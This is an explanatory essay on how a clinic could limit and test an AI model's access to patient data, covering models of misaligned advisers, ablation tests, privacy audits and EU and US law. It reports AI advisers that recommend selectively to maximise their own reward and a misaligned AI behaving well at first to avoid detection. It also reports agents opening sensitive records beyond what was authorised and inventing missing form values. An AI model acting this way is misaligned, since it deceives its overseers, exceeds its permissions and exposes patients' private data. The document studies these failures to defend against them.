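An AI with a known rule for deciding what to say is less dangerous. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a person who guesses "yes" or "no" about several facts and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI knows the facts but scores a point for each "yes". Suppose a clinic is guessing which patients need treatment, and 40% do. The AI's best rule is to recommend treatment for all of them and for two thirds of the others, which means treating 80% of patients, half of whom need it. The clinic has just enough reason to follow the advice, but scores no higher than it would without it.

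They prove that whenever the facts are independent of one another, the person does no better than by ignoring the AI. If the facts are related, the person's score can be at most 1.5 times what it would be without the AI. The clinic loses nothing here because it knows the AI's rule, whereas Fudenberg and Liang's designer does not know the rule.

Programs can learn this kind of selective honesty by trial and error. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) simulated a professor who gains whenever a recruiter hires a student, and a recruiter who gains only from hiring strong students. A third of the students were strong. The professor usually settled on one of two rules, one of which was to recommend every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. The recruiter earned an average of 0.06 points per student,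 compared with 0.33 under full honesty. In the paper's general model, an informant has to be more honest when the other side can observe more itself, which is a reason for a clinic to keep its own sources of information.

### Base rates, attributes and repeated decisions

The check on the AI's report is only as good as the clinic's own estimate of how many patients need treatment. A clinic that wrongly believes the share is 45% would accept a report that half of a group containing 90% of its patients need treatment. If the estimate comes from recorded diagnoses, it may also miss people who never reached a doctor. The check would be worthless if the AI supplied the estimate.

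The model also assumes that the designer can find or construct an attribute with any chosen limits on what it reveals, which is a harder assumption to meet. To guarantee that at least 25% of every distinguishable group needs treatment, a clinic would already have to know a good deal about who needs it. Real data also mixes information together, so a doctor's note that marks an urgent case may reveal that another patient is healthy. But clinics know more than the model assumes. A nurse would question a report that patients with failing kidneys never need care, even if the averages matched.

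The model also covers only one round of decisions. In the example with groups A and B, a clinic that could see results quickly would soon notice the problem. If two thirds of group B really needed treatment, the chance that none of the first five patients benefited would be (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. But a misaligned AI could avoid detection by behaving well at first, and some harms take years to appear. Fudenberg and Liang point out that delegating early would reveal something about the AI's alignment but risk harm, and they do not work out how to balance the two.

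### Discounting extreme advice

A clinic can also limit how strongly it reacts to what the AI says. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models an adviser that reports its true estimate with a known probability *a* and otherwise may report anything. The rule that gives the person being advised the best guaranteed result is to accept moderate estimates as they stand and replace extreme ones with the nearest estimate inside a "trust region".

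For a question with two possible answers, their equations give the limits of that region. Suppose that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that the AI's honest estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that the person's loss is the squared error of the final estimate. Let *L* be the lower limit. Reports below *L* come from an honest AI whose estimate really is that low, and from a hostile one whose true estimate is above 50% and averages 75%. The person should act on the average of the two:

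[*a* × *L* × *L*/2 + (1 − *a*) × 1/2 × 3/4] / [*a* × *L* + (1 − *a*) × 1/2] = *L*

| Probability that the AI is honest | Estimates to accept as they stand |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI is 90% likely to be honest and reports that a patient is certain to need treatment, the clinic should act as if the probability were 76%. The discount is this large because the clinic is again preparing for the worst case.

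The threshold of one half matches Fudenberg and Liang's result without input limits, but it depends on there being only two answers, because a hostile AI can then cancel out an honest one by giving the opposite answer just as often. If the question is which of ten equally likely diseases a patient has, a hostile AI must spread its false answers over nine diseases. Dworczak and Smolin show that if an honest AI would always know the right disease, advice from an AI of unknown alignment can be useful even when the probability that it is honest is only a little above 10%.

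The two models differ on what to reveal. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the decision-maker should never share her private information with the AI, because she can combine it with the AI's report herself. She can do this because the AI already has its own evidence and she knows how informative that evidence is. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI has only what the designer gives it, so withholding everything means getting no help from it. An assistant that reads scans is closer to the first model if a doctor can add the patient's history afterwards, while one that picks patients from the clinic's own records is closer to the second.

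## How should a deployer decide, stream by stream?

The clinic must decide what its assistant may do with each of its seven data streams, from diagnoses to satisfaction ratings. One workable procedure has seven steps. The clinic first names the true outcome and measures it on a sample of patients. It then gives each stream a role, considers how the stream relates to the proxy and to the true outcome, and tests the assistant with and without that stream. Finally, it runs a limited trial and repeats the checks when people or software change. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and some steps have much better evidence behind them than others.

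### Naming the outcome and measuring it

The clinic begins by writing down the outcome it wants from each of the assistant's jobs, in terms a doctor could check for a single patient. "Better health" is too vague. For the weekly call list, it might choose "has a long-term illness that is out of control and that a nurse could help with". A drafted reply should be medically correct and clear to the patient, and a booking should lead to a visit the patient needs and attends.

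This step requires judgement, because data can't determine whether a nurse should first phone the sickest patients or those a call would help most. The two groups can differ a great deal, as they did in the Medicaid clinics in Washington State.

Next, the clinic measures the outcome directly for some of its patients. Suppose it has 8,000 patients and can afford 300 thorough examinations. It should choose the 300 at random from all 8,000, because the records are least reliable for people who rarely come in. Those people are also the least likely to accept an invitation. If 210 of the 300 attend and most of the other 90 had no way of getting there, the sample will miss the same people as the records do. Paying for taxis and home visits may therefore be worth more than inviting more people.

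The evidence for this step is good, because measures closer to health exposed both the bias in the spending score and the undiagnosed cases in the diabetes survey.

### Giving each stream a role

The clinic then assigns each stream's role separately for each job, because a stream can be useful for one job and harmful for another. Insurance type shows a booking clerk whether a visit is covered, but it has no obvious relevance to deciding who is ill.

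The best-supported rule here is that a signal used to reward the assistant should not also be used as evidence that it works. OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks for both purposes before the failed GPT-4o update. The clinic therefore reserves the star ratings for auditing. Like hiding tests from coding agents, this has a drawback, because the ratings contain facts that the assistant could use. If a patient gives two stars and adds that she prefers letters, staff can copy the preference into her contact details and keep the rating hidden from the assistant.

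A clinic that buys a finished product doesn't choose its training target or reward, but it can ask the vendor in writing what the call-list score predicts, what the developer rewarded, and whether the clinic's records will be used for further training. If the vendor won't answer, the AI's alignment is unknown to the clinic, and Fudenberg and Liang's model then gives the clinic a reason to limit how many patients the data single out.

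### Predicting whether a stream will help

The clinic applies the sign condition to each possible decision input. It checks whether, among patients who look alike in the data it has already connected, the new stream predicts the proxy without predicting illness in the same direction. If so, the stream is likely to do harm.

Suppose the vendor says its score predicts next year's hospital costs. Among patients with the same diagnoses and lab results, those with generous insurance probably cost more but are probably no sicker, so the clinic should leave out insurance type. Missed appointments are a harder case because a woman who misses them may cost less next year by getting less care, and may be sicker for the same reason. Giving that stream to a cost model would push her down the list. If the clinic can persuade the vendor to predict illness instead, as measured in the examinations, the same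 stream might help the clinic find her.

The mathematics behind this step is sound for models that predict a proxy, but it doesn't cover an assistant that drafts replies. The clinic's answers will also mostly be informed guesses, because 300 examinations leave only a handful of patients in each group of similar people.

### Testing the assistant with and without the stream

An ablation test can check those guesses. The clinic produces two call lists for the same week, one with missed appointments connected and one without, and finds out which contains more patients who meet its definition of the true outcome. It doesn't have to examine everyone on both. Let *S* be the number of such patients who appear on both lists, *a* the number who appear only on the first, and *b* the number who appear only on the second. The difference between the lists is

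(*S* + *a*) − (*S* + *b*) = *a* − *b*

so the patients on both lists cancel out. Suppose each list has 200 names and 140 of them are the same. The clinic then needs to examine only the 60 patients who are unique to each list, using doctors who don't know which list a patient came from. If 21 of the 60 on the list with missed appointments turn out to be seriously ill, against 33 of the 60 on the list without, the stream has cost the list 12 patients who needed a call. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 37 percentage points, so the clinic would have reasonable evidence that the stream does harm, but little idea how much.

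Removing streams one at a time can hide their effect. Past spending, insurance type and missed appointments all reveal something about access to care, so removing one may change little while the assistant still has the other two. Seven streams have 2⁷ = 128 possible on/off combinations, which is too many to test. The clinic could first remove these three streams together, and separate their effects only if that makes a difference.

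For drafted replies, staff can run the assistant on a few hundred old messages and ask clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which data the assistant saw. The graders should count mistaken agreement with the patient separately from other errors, because stored notes about people's opinions greatly increased such agreement in tests by Bensal and colleagues.

There is a strong case for ablation tests, as long as the clinic judges them by the true outcome. The harmful extra inputs in the spending model would have passed a test scored by the vendor's own measure.

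### Running a trial and checking again

A better list may not lead to better care. To test this, the clinic could randomly assign half its patients to the new list for six months, with staff approving every message and booking, and then compare the health of the two halves. Random assignment is standard practice in medicine, but the study of the Medicaid clinics did not use it. Before the trial starts, the clinic should use its judgement to decide how long to run it and which results should end it early.

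After that, the clinic repeats the checks when something changes. The vendor might update the model, or patients might discover that writing "chest pain" gets them a faster call. More of them would then write it, making the phrase weaker evidence of an emergency, just as study logs changed meaning once students had chatbots. Examining 30 randomly chosen patients every quarter would give the clinic some chance of noticing such a change. Thirty is a guess, and a clinic with more money should examine more.

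The table shows where the clinic might end up. Another clinic's tests could give different answers, especially for missed appointments.

| Stream | Permitted role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Decision input for all three jobs | Needed for safe care, though incomplete for people who rarely see a doctor |
| Lab results | Decision input for the call list and replies | Close to the true outcome, and can prevent dangerous advice |
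| Past spending | Audit data | Depends on access to care, but managers need to know what the programme costs |
| Missed appointments | Decision input for booking, and for the call list only if the ablation test supports it | May show that a patient has trouble reaching care, but would mislead a model that predicts cost |
| Insurance type | Audit data, with staff checking coverage for bookings | More closely linked to revenue than to illness |
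| Patient messages | Decision input for replies, limited to the current conversation and earlier ones on the same subject | Needed to answer, but a long history could reveal who responds to flattery |
| Satisfaction ratings | Audit data | As a reward, they would encourage flattery |
| New examinations | Audit data | The only direct measure of the true outcome. If the vendor trains on some of them, the clinic needs others for checking |

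### How much does a task need?

The clinic still has to turn the table into limits on what the assistant can open. The usual principle is data minimisation, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) defines as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires.

Agents make this harder to apply. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which fields the program reads. An agent gets a request in plain language, such as "sort out Mrs Shah's referral", and works out which records to open. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", so that almost any data seem necessary. It proposes tying minimisation to the task the user authorised.

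Minimisation can't replace the first step of the procedure, because which data are necessary depends on the purpose. If the clinic's stated purpose is to predict costs, insurance type is necessary.

It also addresses only how much data an agent gets. Under contextual integrity, an account of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

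Suppose a patient writes to her nurse that she has started drinking again. She is both the sender and the subject, the nurse is the recipient, and the terms are that the clinic will use the message for her care. If the assistant passes the message to the billing department, or the vendor uses it for training, the recipient and the terms have changed. She could reasonably call either flow a breach, even if it were small and useful to somebody. Contextual integrity can also support sharing more, since few patients would object if their whole medical history reached the surgeon about to operate on them.

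The idea helps with roles, because a rating that a patient gave to improve the service becomes a different flow when it is used to train a commercial product. But it relies on existing shared norms, and patients have had only a few years to form expectations of software agents, compared with centuries for doctors.

*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the decision with a filter that runs on the user's device and limits what a remote agent sees. A small model scores each item on the screen for how sensitive it is and, separately, for how necessary it is to the current task. The filter removes unnecessary items, replaces necessary but sensitive content with a placeholder, and passes on the rest. This works for a verification code that pops up while an agent is answering an email, because the agent doesn't need the code. It would work less well in a clinic,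 because a blood sugar reading is sensitive and the assistant needs the actual number, not a placeholder.

### What agents open when nobody stops them

An audit from June 2026 suggests that if a clinic connected everything and told the assistant to use only what it needs, the instruction would often fail. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks with invented records. For each task, the researchers decided in advance which data the agent needed to complete it correctly, and made sure the agent could get those data without opening anything else. In one medical task, the agent needed two blood sugar results. It could request only those two fields, or request the whole record and also receive the patient's home address and national identity number.

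All ten agents sometimes opened sensitive data they did not need, from 6.8% of tasks for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. In 45.6% of all tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 opened such data and then disclosed sensitive information when the researchers asked a follow-up question.

Zhang and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt that described the kinds of excess to avoid, and tested it on five agents.

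| Agent | Opened unneeded data, no instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.6% | 6.9% |

More than half of the problem remained in every case. Marking data as confidential did not reliably fix it either. In the follow-up, disclosure by five of the ten agents was at least three percentage points higher on tasks with such markings than on tasks without them. These were different tasks, so the markings may not have been the cause.

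The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers built every task around an opportunity to take too much data. The newest models in the audit are also about a year old. The audit's definition of "necessary" is strict and excludes anything that merely confirms an answer or adds context. A clinic that applied this definition carelessly could hide a patient's kidney disease from an assistant answering a question about knee pain. To avoid that, the clinic has to define the task as giving safe advice, not just answering the question.

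### When a required field is missing

Giving an agent less data creates another problem. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported what agents do when a web form requires something the user has not supplied. The agents had to complete a job application, a product return, a travel booking or a medical intake form. Each received a summary with everything the form required except one field. The missing item was in more sensitive files or account pages, which the agent could reach but the user had not authorised it to use. The form suggested that extra details would be helpful, but it contained no hidden commands.

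Agents often looked through sensitive sources. In the medical task, GPT-5.4 opened an average of 16.7% of them when the summary was complete and 58.3% when one field was missing. After reading those sources, agents tended to put some of the contents into optional parts of the form. Across three agent frameworks, completed forms scored an average of 36% on a scale where 100% means disclosing every category of sensitive information about the user. They also contained 39% of the available details about other people, such as relatives.

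The missing field did not always have this effect. In the job application, three models made up an email address in every run instead of searching for the real one. In the travel task, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because they had no missing field to deal with and focused more on the form's suggestions.

Cheong and colleagues also told agents which sources they could open and which fields they could submit, and told them to leave a field blank if the permitted sources lacked the information. The share of runs that succeeded without any unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%. But the overall success rate fell to 29.8%, from a baseline the paper gives as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another. On the medical form, these instructions stopped all unauthorised disclosure, but agents still opened sensitive sources they had been told to avoid.

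A separate check just before submission worked better. Another model compared the finished form with the summary and deleted optional entries that the summary did not support. This lowered the score for disclosures about the user from 32.4% to 1.2%, while task success stayed at 65%. However, the check didn't stop the agent from reading the sensitive sources, and it didn't change required fields, so GPT-5.4 sometimes disclosed private details in them.

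Removing access is therefore a stronger control than an instruction to use less. Neither study compared the two directly, but an assistant whose account lacks permission to read insurance records can't open them, however it interprets its instructions. The clinic should enforce its table with permissions wherever its software allows, down to single fields, and use instructions for the rest. It should also give the assistant an acceptable way to handle a missing value, because an agent that can't find one may invent it. The simplest is to leave the field blank and ask a nurse. Some coding agents behaved better when they had a similar option to call for a person.

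### What the law requires

The law sets limits on some of these choices but leaves most of them to the clinic. In the European Union, the main rule on minimisation is Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Because the data must be adequate, a clinic that gives its assistant too little information to advise patients safely also breaks the rule.

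The EU's AI Act also requires deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to make sure that any input data they control are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose (*Article 26*, paragraph 4, as reproduced by the European Commission). The Act's definition of input data, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, includes data that a system acquires directly, so it should cover files that an agent opens on its own initiative.

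This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many in education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. This amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

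Annex III lists software that evaluates what students have learned and software for emergency patient triage. Software that produces a private clinic's call list may fall outside the high-risk class unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Even where the duty applies, it wouldn't have prevented the problem with the health algorithm, because past spending is relevant to patients' needs in the ordinary sense of the word, and the developer chooses the training target.

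The same amendment makes it easier to audit for bias. Its new Article 4a lets deployers exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to run such checks. Deployers that do must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also can't share it with anyone else, so a clinic would have to run the check itself rather than send patients' ethnicity to the vendor.

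Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* does not mention any particular kind of data. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and exclude written text. A tutoring program therefore may not use a webcam to infer that a student is frustrated, but the ban doesn't stop it from inferring this from what she types. The medical exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. If the clinic's assistant listened to phone calls, it could not use the nurses' voices to judge their mood.

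The ban's boundary is unclear in places. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a system that monitors students' attention as an example of a banned system, although attention is arguably not an emotion.

A 2024 US health department rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers software and paper flowcharts, and probably a list used to decide which patients a nurse calls. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025. Insurance type and past spending are not among the listed inputs, but the general ban applies whatever inputs a tool uses. The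 rule does not require providers to remove race from every tool, which is sensible given the diabetes results.

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health insurers and to organisations that review treatment requests for them. If they use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary, the AI must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and can't rely only on data about groups. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law also bars the use of patient data beyond its stated purpose. It would not cover the clinic's call list, but it would cover the clinic if it reviewed treatment requests for an insurer.

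### Who should choose?

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for a piece of work, not the agent, set the limits together with a data steward, a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field. This is sensible, but the list leaves out the people the data describe.

Patients know things that the records don't contain. A manager who sees three missed appointments may assume that the patient doesn't care, when in fact the last bus leaves at four. Nurses know which diagnoses doctors enter out of habit, and students could have warned their school that the questions in its maths program repeated. The clinic might put two or three patients on the group that approves the table, including somebody who has often missed appointments, along with a nurse who will make the calls. No study cited here has tested whether such a group makes better choices, so this suggestion rests on a judgement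 about who has relevant knowledge and whose interests are at stake. The finance director has a legitimate interest in costs, but shouldn't choose the training target alone.

The law requires less than this. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will have to tell people that such a system helps make decisions about them, and employers will have to inform staff before using a high-risk system at work. Neither duty gives patients or students a say in which data the system reads.

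Individual consent is also no substitute for testing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, cite research showing that people often disagree about which details are sensitive. That is a good reason to let each patient keep her messages out of the assistant's memory. But she can't tell from a consent form that giving the assistant her insurance type would lower her place on the call list, so someone at the clinic has to test for that.

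### Does restriction cost accuracy?

This caution sometimes makes the assistant worse, as happened with the strictest memory filter and the cancer model without race. A clinic that disconnects a stream because it sounds intrusive could harm patients.

But restricting data can also leave performance intact. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of the tasks, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 86.5%, and opened unneeded data less than half as often, although agents that completed more tasks tended to open more of it. A prediction model that loses an input can get worse at predicting the proxy but better at predicting the true outcome, so a vendor who warns that accuracy will fall should say whether that means accuracy on the proxy or on the true outcome.

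Where there is a real loss, the clinic has to decide how much to accept. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an approach from database privacy in which the analyst first sets how good the answer must be, and the system then reveals as little as possible while meeting that standard. The clinic could likewise decide how many seriously ill patients the call list must include, then choose the smallest set of streams that meets that target. If leaving out patients' messages meant missing three such patients a month, the clinic might well connect the messages, perhaps only those from the past few weeks.
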